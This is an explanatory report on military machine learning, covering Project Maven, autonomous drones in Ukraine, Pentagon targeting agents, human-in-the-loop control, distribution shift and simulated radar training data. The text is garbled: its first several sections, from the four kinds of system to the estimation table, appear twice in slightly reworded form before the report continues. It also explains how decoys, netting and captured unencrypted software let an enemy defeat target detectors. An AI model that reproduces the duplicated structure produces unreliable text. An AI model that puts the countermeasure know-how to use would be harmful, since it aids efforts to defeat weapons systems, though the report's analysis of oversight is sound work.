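# Human control and oversight of military machine learning systems when the conditions of use are uncertain

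## What military machine learning systems do, and what is unknown when they are built

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect data, such as drone images with every vehicle marked, and adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks closely enough. Armed forces use such models to recognise objects in imagery, rank options for commanders, guide weapons and, more recently, draft and search documents. The Department of Defense had reported 378 separate uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

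Engineers train military machine learning systems on examples from places and times they can access. Militaries then use the systems later and elsewhere, often against people who want them to fail. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output or can stop the system, but that person's task also depends on conditions that nobody knew when the system was built.

### Four kinds of system, by output

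An object recognition system takes an image and outputs a label, such as "truck", and a position. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. In testimony titled *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and engineers who wanted models to alert the analysts when something of interest appeared. In the present version, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). A nomination is a system's proposal to treat a detected object or person as a military target.

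Decision-support systems filter, rank or recommend, and leave the formal decision to a person. Maven has grown into such a system, the Maven Smart System, which is built by Palantir. It combines many intelligence feeds and proposes which weapon to assign to which target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's claim that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day. Stanley did not say how many of those targets the system had nominated or how many nominations were wrong, so the figure measures pace but not accuracy.

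An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further human action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that US submissions to the United Nations use a similar definition, which critics consider broad enough to include naval mines. Russia's V2U drone is a recent example that relies on machine learning. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* cites a Ukrainian analysis of wreckage. According to that analysis, an Nvidia computer ran the targeting software, and versions from late 2025 carried no external communications hardware, which would prevent an operator from controlling the drone in flight. The analysis comes from a party to the war, but wreckage can show whether a drone carried a radio.

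Other cases are less clear. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. McAuliffe writes that people picked the general area and software picked the strike point. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline about what appears to be the same strike. The practice continues. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) records a strike on Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December.

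The newest kind of system produces text and carries out office tasks. A language model generates text in reply to instructions, and an agent is a language model with tools that let it work through several steps. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, has offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini since August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials intend the ChatGPT version for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. A Pentagon task force built one agent for the team handling World Cup security to write spot reports, which are short accounts of an event on the ground. The task force's lead told an audience that reporting time fell from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This is the task force's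 own figure, and it does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

Some products cross these boundaries. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 press release from the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agents that scan intelligence and present commanders with targeting options within seconds. According to the release, the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The agents still determine which findings reach the commander and in what form.

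### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the system's actions once it is active.

Each label describes a system at one moment, and the same system can fit several labels in turn. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian-language article that relays Business Insider, describes drones with "target lock". The operator picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues to the target by itself. The operator was in the loop when choosing the target but is out of it for the final approach, and cannot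 call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to the labels on similar grounds, pointing to loitering munitions, drones that search for a target and crash into it, which may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes as the mission requires. An advisory system may also shape a lethal decision that a person formally takes. The standards differ on which of these arrangements amounts to adequate control.

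### An invented vehicle detector

In an invented example, an army buys a detector that analyses video from surveillance drones and draws a box round every vehicle it classes as military. It is meant to spare analysts hours of watching empty road. An intelligence analyst at a brigade headquarters looks at each box and accepts or rejects it. Only accepted boxes go to an officer with the authority to order a strike, so a human is in the loop. In the developer's tests, the detector found 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 5% of civilian ones. Nobody has yet decided how long the analyst will have for each box.

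### What is missing at each step of the life cycle

Work on such a system starts with a requirement, a statement of what the armed force wants. For the invented detector, it might be to find military vehicles in daylight drone video. Whoever writes the requirement knows the task and perhaps a likely opponent, but has to guess the country and season in which the system will be used, and what equipment the opponent will have by then. In a fast-moving war, the requirement can become outdated. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* opens with a September 2026 remark by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, that new drone technology sometimes overtakes a purchase before it is complete. Some tools have no such requirement. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026) describes software with which any Pentagon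 employee can build an agent using plain language, so each agent's purpose and its maker's skill are unknown until someone builds it.

Engineers lack training data about the enemy. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an adversary tries to conceal its most valuable and often rare capabilities, which leaves the fewest examples where they matter most. Stanley's testimony describes the Pentagon's planned regional computing centres, which would fine-tune models, meaning train them further on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as one on equipment found in the Indo-Pacific. This would partly address the lack of data if planners have picked the right region.

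During training, software adjusts the model to reduce its average error over the collected examples. In the simplest case every image counts equally, so if one image in fifty shows snow, snow gets a fiftieth of the weight. Nobody knows yet how often it will snow on the battlefield. Engineers must also set the confidence score above which the detector draws a box. A lower threshold finds more military vehicles but also flags more civilian ones. The right setting depends on how many civilians will be nearby and how carefully an analyst will check a false box, and the engineers don't know either of these.

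Testing replaces some of these guesses with measurements, but only for the conditions tested. In a hypothetical case from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, developers train a weapon on varied terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe. They repeatedly tune it against that one setting, and it then performs worse in tropical terrain, even though the training data covered such terrain. A test before fielding also has to use stand-ins for the opponent and for the wartime user, who may be exhausted and in a hurry.

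At approval, an official judges whether the evidence is sufficient for the use described in the file. For a new weapon, this may include a legal review. The file does not show whether commanders will later keep to that use. A US authority to operate, the permission to run software on a defence network, can take up to 18 months, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for ways to shorten this. Faster approval would give the evidence less time to become outdated, but officials may have less of it to review.

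Fielding a system immediately removes much of the uncertainty about its conditions of use, because the place, season and traffic can now be observed, but the users keep changing. An official said at a conference held by Harper's outlet that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Tom's Hardware gave a lower count of "more than 20,000 active users" in March, perhaps using a narrower definition, but all the counts suggest that many people were new to the system.

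When engineers then update the model with data from use, earlier test results no longer describe the version in service. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), people at Army Cyber Command check its agents' work daily, retrain the agents where necessary and gradually widen what they may do alone. People can usually look up what happened on a network, but after a strike they may never learn whether the truck they hit was carrying ammunition, because nobody inspects the wreck. Keeping track of every agent's performance is also a major challenge, according to a US defence official cited in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Opponents learn from use too. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts warn Russia's recent daytime drone attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems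 for later attacks.

### What planners can estimate, and what they cannot

The missing facts fall under seven headings, and under each of them planners can find out something in advance.

| Unknown | What planners can estimate | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and weather | The range of landscapes and seasons, from maps, climate records and sample flights | Which of them the fighting will take place in |
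| Sensor | Resolution, noise and viewing angle, on a test range | Damage, dirt and substitute cameras after losses |
| Enemy adaptation | Camouflage and decoys already in use | The countermeasure that follows contact with the system |
| Civilians present | Peacetime population and traffic | Where people flee, and in what vehicles |
| User skill | The performance of trained users in exercises | Who replaces them, and in what state |
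| Communications | Range and link losses in normal flight | When and how heavily the enemy jams |
| Later change of purpose | Uses already under discussion | Uses that somebody thinks of after fielding |

Planners can estimate a quantity if they can sample it now and if it does not react to the system. Most of what remains unknown depends on a choice that somebody has yet to make. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the limit of estimation with a fair coin. Many flips will establish that heads comes up half the time, but the next flip remains as uncertain as before. They also give the example of predicting what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors, which seems to me closer to the military case.

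## What military machine learning systems do, and what is unknown when they are built

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect data, such as drone images with every vehicle marked, and adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks closely enough. Armed forces use such models to recognise objects in imagery, rank options for commanders, guide weapons and, more recently, draft and search documents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, counts 378 separate uses that the Department of Defense had reported by February 2026.

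Engineers train a military machine learning system on examples from places and times for which they could get data. Militaries then use the system later and elsewhere, often against people who want it to fail. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output or can stop the system, but that person's task also depends on conditions that nobody knew when the system was built.

### Four kinds of system, by output

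An object recognition system takes in an image and outputs a label, such as "truck", and a position. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and engineers who wanted models to flag anything of interest that appeared. In the present version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. When a system proposes treating a detected object or person as a military target, the proposal is called a nomination.

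Decision-support systems filter, rank or recommend, and leave the formal decision to a person. Maven has grown into one. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product, combines many intelligence feeds and proposes which weapon to assign to which target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's claim that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley did not say how many of those targets began as a machine's nomination or how many nominations were wrong, so the figure measures the pace of strikes but not accuracy.

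An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further human action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that US submissions to the United Nations use a similar definition, which critics find broad enough to include naval mines. Russia's V2U drone is a recent example that relies on machine learning. According to a Ukrainian analysis of wreckage, reported in McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, an Nvidia computer ran the targeting software, and versions from late 2025 carried no external communications hardware, which would rule out control by an operator in flight. The analysis comes from a party to the war, but wreckage can show whether a radio is missing.

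Other cases are less clear. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. McAuliffe writes that people picked the general area and software picked the strike point. Katola's (2026) headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, makes a stronger claim about what appears to be the same strike. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) records a later attack with autonomously guided drones, on Kyiv on 2 December.

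The newest kind produces text and carries out office tasks. A language model generates text in reply to instructions, and an agent is a language model with access to tools that let it work through several steps. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, has offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini since August 2026. Officials intend the ChatGPT version for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. One military agent writes spot reports, which are short accounts of an event on the ground. The head of the Pentagon team that built it says it cut the work from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team's figure does not show whether the reports are accurate.

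Some products cross these boundaries. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 press release from the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (DOW), announced agents that scan intelligence and present commanders with targeting options within seconds. The release says the network does not autonomously select or strike targets, but the agents still determine which findings reach the commander and in what form.

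### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the system's actions once it is active.

The same system can fit different labels at different moments. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian-language article that relays Business Insider, describes drones with "target lock". The operator picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues to the target on its own. The operator, who was in the loop when the target was chosen, is out of it for the final approach and cannot call off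 the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to the labels on similar grounds. They point to loitering munitions, drones that search for a target and crash into it, which may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes as the mission requires. An advisory system may also shape a lethal decision that a person formally makes. The standards differ on which of these arrangements amounts to adequate control.

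### An invented vehicle detector

In an invented example, an army buys a detector that analyses video from surveillance drones and draws a box round every vehicle it classes as military. It is meant to spare analysts hours of watching empty road. An intelligence analyst at a brigade headquarters must accept or reject each box, so a human is in the loop. Accepted boxes go to an officer who has the authority to order a strike. In the developer's tests, the detector found 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 5% of civilian ones. Nobody has yet decided how long the analyst will have for each box.

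### What is missing at each step of the life cycle

Work on such a system starts with a requirement, which states what the armed force wants. For the invented detector, it might be to find military vehicles in daylight drone video. Whoever writes the requirement knows the task and perhaps a likely opponent, but has to guess the country, the season and the equipment the opponent will have when the system is used. In a fast-moving war, the requirement also becomes outdated. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* opens with a September 2026 remark by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, that new drone technology sometimes overtakes a purchase before the purchase is complete. Some tools have no such requirement. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026) describes software with which any Pentagon employee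 can build an agent in plain language, so the purpose of each agent and the skill of its maker are unknown until someone makes one.

Engineers also lack data on the enemy. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that an adversary tries to conceal its most valuable and often rare capabilities, which leaves the fewest examples where they matter most. Stanley's testimony describes regional computing centres, planned by the Pentagon, that would fine-tune models, meaning train them further on a smaller and more specific dataset, for instance on equipment typical of the Indo-Pacific. This would partly address the shortage if planners have picked the right region.

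During training, software adjusts the model to reduce its average error over the collected examples. In the simplest case, the make-up of the dataset determines how much each condition counts in that average. If one image in fifty shows snow, snow gets a fiftieth of the weight, but nobody knows yet how often it will snow on the battlefield. Engineers must also set the confidence score above which the detector draws a box. A lower threshold finds more military vehicles but also flags more civilian ones. The engineers don't know how many civilians will be present or how carefully an analyst will check a false box, and the right threshold depends on both.

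Testing replaces some of these guesses with measurements, but only for the conditions tested. In a hypothetical case from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, developers train a weapon on varied terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe. They tune it repeatedly against that one setting, and it then performs worse in tropical terrain, which the training data had covered. A test before fielding also has to use stand-ins for the opponent and for the wartime user, who may be exhausted and rushed.

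At approval, an official judges whether there is enough evidence to support the use described in the file. For a new weapon, this may include a legal review. The official cannot tell from the file whether commanders will later keep to that use. A US authority to operate, the permission to run software on a defence network, can take up to 18 months, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for ways to shorten this. The evidence ages during a slow approval, but a faster process may leave the official with less evidence to examine.

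Fielding a system immediately resolves much of the uncertainty about its conditions of use, because the place, season and traffic can now be observed. The users, however, keep changing. Harper quotes an official who put Maven's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Tom's Hardware gave a lower count of "more than 20,000 active users" in March, perhaps using a narrower definition, but all the counts suggest that many people are new to the system.

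Once a system is in use, engineers update its model with data from that use, and earlier test results no longer describe the version in service. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), people at Army Cyber Command check its agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and gradually widen what they may do alone. People can often look up what happened on a network, but after a strike they may never learn whether the system identified a target correctly, because nobody inspects the wrecked truck to see whether it carried shells. A US defence official also says in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge. Opponents may learn from use too, as Kryzhanivska reports that analysts warn Russia's recent daytime drone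 attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later ones.

### What planners can estimate, and what they cannot

The missing facts fall under seven headings, and under each of them planners can find out something in advance.

| Unknown | What planners can estimate | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and weather | The range of landscapes and seasons, from maps, climate records and sample flights | Which of them the fighting will take place in |
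| Sensor | Resolution, noise and viewing angle, on a test range | Damage, dirt and substitute cameras after losses |
| Enemy adaptation | Camouflage and decoys already in use | The countermeasure that follows contact with the system |
| Civilians present | Peacetime population and traffic | Where people flee, and in what vehicles |
| User skill | The performance of trained users in exercises | Who replaces them, and in what state |
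| Communications | Range and link losses in normal flight | When and how heavily the enemy jams |
| Later change of purpose | Uses already under discussion | Uses that somebody thinks of after fielding |

Planners can estimate a quantity if they can sample it now and if it does not react to the system. Most of what remains uncertain depends on choices that people have not yet made. Probasco and colleagues explain the limit with a fair coin. Many flips will establish that heads comes up half the time, but the next flip remains as uncertain as before. They also mention guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors, which is a closer comparison because an opponent, unlike a coin, changes play after watching yours. Opponents can adapt faster when they capture equipment. Katola reports that Ukrainian investigators found the drone's object-recognition software unencrypted, and anyone who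 can read such code can look for ways to defeat it.

A manufacturer can measure only some causes of lost communications before a drone is used. UNIAN notes that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break a drone's satellite link, which the manufacturer can measure in trial flights. Jamming depends on what the enemy decides to do, so trial flights cannot establish when or how it will happen.

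An armed force's own decision to change a system's purpose can be just as hard to foresee. Maven began with drone video, and ExecutiveGov reports that Stanley now lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its uses. The human role can also change while the software stays the same. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that two Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, served as aids under extensive oversight before October 2023. Afterwards, one person in those reports said, "we put everything into automated systems". Nobody could have predicted that change by testing the software. However, an armed force can restrict its own later choices in writing, which it cannot do with the enemy's.

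### Distribution shift

Several of these unknowns have a common mathematical form. Write *x* for an input, here a patch of video, and *y* for its correct label, military or civilian. P_train(x, y) is the probability of each combination of input and label in the training data, and P_use(x, y) is the same thing where the system operates. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

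A joint probability factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), and each of the three standard forms of shift is a change in a different factor.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, snow may cover the vehicles in an image without changing which of them are tanks. The model may still fail, because it approximates the link between image and label well only where it had plenty of examples. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany, where a model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in the other two places. How much accuracy drops after such a move has to be measured.

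The frequency of the classes can change, so that P(y) differs while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the invented detector keeps its two rates. Among 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, it correctly nominates 90 and wrongly nominates 45 of the 900 civilian ones. Its precision, the share of nominations that are correct, is 90/135, or 67%. On a road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it makes 18 correct nominations and 49 wrong ones, and precision falls to 27%. The detector distinguishes the two classes as well as before, but the analyst now has to reject nearly three in four boxes instead of one in three.

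The meaning of a label can change, which alters P(y | x). If a militia starts moving its fighters in the same white pickup trucks that farmers drive, the correct label for an image may differ from last month's even though the image is the same. More pictures of pickups will not help unless someone gives them new labels, and sometimes nothing in the picture distinguishes a militia's truck from a farmer's. An adaptive enemy can cause all three forms at once by repainting its vehicles, keeping most of them under cover and using civilian vans for the rest of its transport.

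The formula does not include user skill or communications. Even if the mix of images and labels for the hypothetical detector were exactly the same in use as in training, the strike could still go wrong because the analyst was new or the order to stop never got through.

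## Training data collected before the place of use is known

Developers who do not know where a system will operate usually train it on a combination of footage that an armed force already holds, images staged on a test range, data from a war that others are fighting, and simulated data. Each source leaves out something different, so developers can partly fill the gaps in one with another, but some gaps are common to all four.

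### Where the images come from

Archive footage shows the places where an armed force has already been, and it contains few images of opponents the force has yet to fight. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project's early video came largely from the Middle East and its surroundings because US drones were flying there. The team had several years of older recordings, but they were stored in cupboards and did not fit the current systems, so the team had to get permission to collect a new stream of video.

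On a test range, engineers know exactly which vehicle each image shows and can record it from every side, but the surroundings vary little. MSTAR, a public set of airborne radar images that researchers have used since the 1990s, covers ten classes of vehicle at almost every compass angle. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that, to their knowledge, all the vehicles stood on the same field. Engineers also need access to the vehicles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* pointed out in 2021 that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles.

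Battlefield data shows a real enemy in real weather, including damaged vehicles and scenes filmed through dirty lenses. However, it comes from one war, and mostly from flights that were able to send back images. If jamming cuts a drone's video link two kilometres short of the target, nobody receives the footage from those last two kilometres, although a later model may have to work in those conditions.

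Simulation can put any vehicle in any setting if someone has a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and knows how the setting affects the image. The simulated images leave out whatever the modeller did not know about or think to include.

### How many of the vehicles are military

None of these sources is likely to contain military and civilian vehicles in the proportion that the system will meet. Engineers choose the proportion on a range and in a simulation, and combat drones fly to where the enemy is. As the comparison of two roads showed, this changes the invented detector's precision even if its skill stays the same. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, its rates of 90% and 5% give

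precision = 0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

On a range where half the vehicles are military, precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, compared with 67% on the road where one in ten vehicles is military. Precision falls to 50% when about one vehicle in nineteen is military, and the share could be lower than that on many roads behind a front.

The confidence scores mislead in the same way. Suppose half the vehicles in the detector's training set were military, and nine in ten of the boxes it scored at 90% on those images held a military vehicle, which is odds of nine to one. On the road where one vehicle in ten is military, the starting odds are nine times worse, so a box with the same score is as likely to be wrong as right, although the screen still shows 90%. Engineers can correct the score with one multiplication if they know the local proportion, but that depends on civilian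 traffic in wartime, and peacetime counts are a poor guide to it.

Planners sometimes accept a weak model because they expect most of the objects in an area to be hostile. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports hearing this argument from people in the US military effort about a war in the western Pacific. They argued that commercial ships would have had time to leave a given area of sea, so everything left would be hostile, and an algorithm that could tell only that something was there would be good enough. The arithmetic supports this as long as the other ships do leave. If nine in ten ships are hostile, a hypothetical detector that flags 60% of hostile ships and 30% of the rest will be right about 95% of the ships it flags. If fishing boats stay and only half the ships are hostile, that figure falls to 67%. The safety of such a system therefore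 depends almost entirely on whether the other ships have left, which the training data cannot establish.

### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven's early results show how little one can learn from a single accuracy figure. The project sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017, and within a week of the first combat trials it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections in the early deployment in Somalia were wrong. The two accounts may concern different places and versions, but they could both be true of one system. If one vehicle in fifty on a road is military, a hypothetical detector could classify 95% of all vehicles correctly,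 mostly by leaving civilian vehicles unmarked, even though 73% of the vehicles it marks as military are civilian.

Accuracy fell further when the system was used in new places. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms did not recognise tanks, could not pick out those with their turrets blown off, and missed objects in snow. Analysts need to identify destroyed tanks to know whether a strike has worked, and a model that mistakes wrecks for working tanks would lead them back to the same target.

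These figures come from a journalist's account of interviews, and she gives no sample sizes and does not define a detection score. She also reports that the team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline for the same work. A score of 30% therefore does not show how much worse the software was than an analyst in the snow. It is hard to doubt that the software did worse in the snow, however, because the people who described the failures had built and used the system and had little reason to exaggerate.

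A change of sensor can reduce a system's performance as much as a change of country. An experimental US Air Force target recognition program reported 90% confidence in its answers but was right only about 25% of the time once the sensor and viewing angle changed, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. At sea, Manson says, a drop of spray can disrupt tracking on a boat that has only one camera. A second camera would help more in that case than additional pictures of ships.

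### Learning from simulated radar images

Radar research provides better-documented evidence because researchers publish their designs and test on shared datasets. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes that a moving antenna collects, so it works at night and in bad weather. A tank's image changes a great deal with the viewing angle, the ground under the tank and the position of its turret. Nobody can collect radar images of every combination, so several groups have trained models on simulated images and tested them on measured ones.

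The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset for this purpose, SAMPLE, in 2019. It pairs about 1,300 measured images of ten classes of vehicle with simulated counterparts. Camus and colleagues report that by 2021 a model trained only on the simulated images could classify the measured ones with almost 95% accuracy. The dataset makes the task easy, so this result doesn't show that simulation has solved the problem. Its makers used detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles to make the simulations match. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle and leave out the views from straight ahead and directly to the side, which may be the hardest to classify. The simulated backgrounds are less faithful. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that they are modelled as a uniform rough surface, which gives visibly different noise and ground reflections from those in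 the measured images.

An earlier paper from Camus's group, *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), used a harder test. The vehicles in the measured images were not exactly aligned with their simulated counterparts, and for two of the ten classes, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, the simulated model could differ from the real vehicle. The best of the published methods reached 49%, about 41 points below its result on the original data. Randomly shifting the training images horizontally and vertically raised the best result to 66%. The group still called the test "very favorable", because three quarters of the simulated images matched the real vehicles and the range of angles was as narrow as before.

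The group's 2026 study, funded by the French defence ministry, started with less information about the targets. The researchers took one off-the-shelf 3D model per class from the internet, gave its surfaces generic radar properties, and simulated radar images of it at every half degree of rotation and from three heights. This produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. Classifiers trained only on these images correctly classified about 86% of the measured MSTAR images.

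They then changed only the simulated ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil beneath it, so rougher soil alters the vehicle's own signature.

| Simulated ground in the training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |

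A difference of four points between two plausible kinds of rough ground is small compared with the collapse in Maven's performance in snow, but it comes from a detail that a human analyst would hardly notice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this weakness brittleness, a rapid decline in performance under variations that people would expect to be irrelevant. The experiment also changes only one factor at a time, whereas a real move to another theatre changes the ground, the sensor and the vehicles together.

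The 86% may overstate performance in the field. Every test image showed one of the ten classes the model had learned, so it never had to reject an unfamiliar vehicle. The researchers also found the best ground by comparing scores on measured images, which a developer preparing for an unknown theatre would not have.

### An enemy who changes

An army, unlike a green background, can react to a model. Simple countermeasures would affect the invented detector in different ways. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, it draws 90 correct boxes and 45 wrong ones. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that look real enough for the detector to flag 90 of them, the analyst has 90 more wrong boxes to check and precision falls from 67% to 40%. If the enemy instead hides its vehicles under netting and the detector finds only half as many, precision falls to 50% and the total number of boxes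 drops from 135 to 90. The analyst then has less work, and headquarters may mistake the drop in boxes for a drop in enemy activity.

An opponent may also switch equipment. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes a hypothetical start-up that sells a radar system for detecting small drones. The start-up tests the system in urban and rural areas, and the data seem varied enough, but they include only fixed-wing drones. Attackers who have previously used fixed-wing drones then send one with rotors to a large public event, and the system misses it.

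Jamming removes the most contested flights from the recorded data, as described above, and pushes armed forces towards target lock and other software that can finish an attack without a link to the operator. In Ukraine, some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Manson told The Wire China that this is not expected to work in an invasion of Taiwan, and the Pentagon sees the problem as strengthening the case for autonomy.

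The obvious response to a changing enemy is to retrain models often, and Ukraine has the best supply of data for doing so. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened the country's battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software. Fedorov spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports that the datasets are constantly updated. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates the scale of collection. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the footage includes events that no test range would stage, such as a soldier jumping aside or a driver swerving to escape a drone.

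Innovation at the front runs in cycles of months or sometimes weeks, according to *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, an article from the US think tank CEPA. That pace is for technology in general. To update the model on a drone, somebody has to collect new images, label them, retrain the model, test it and install it on aircraft that are already with their units. If the enemy changed its camouflage every eight weeks and an update took six weeks from first sighting to installation, the drones would have a current model for two weeks in every eight. Shortening the update to two weeks would raise that to six. Testing is the easiest step to shorten, but it is also the step that would show whether the new model has become worse at something else.

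### What carries over from Ukraine

An ally that expects to meet Russian vehicles in eastern Europe could reuse much of the Ukrainian data. The vehicles, the cameras on small drones and the way people run from the drones would be similar, and the vegetation and snow would be partly similar. Some of the data would also be useful outside the region, because other armies use Soviet-designed vehicles and soldiers under a drone probably behave in much the same way everywhere.

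The data contains little information about a Chinese destroyer, a harbour full of fishing boats or a tropical town. What Maven had learned in the desert and the Philippines failed quickly in Ukraine, which suggests that engineers should expect a severe drop in performance in such places until measurements show otherwise. Footage from combat flights also probably contains many soldiers and military vehicles but comparatively few buses, so a model trained on it gets fewer examples of what it must avoid than of what it must find.

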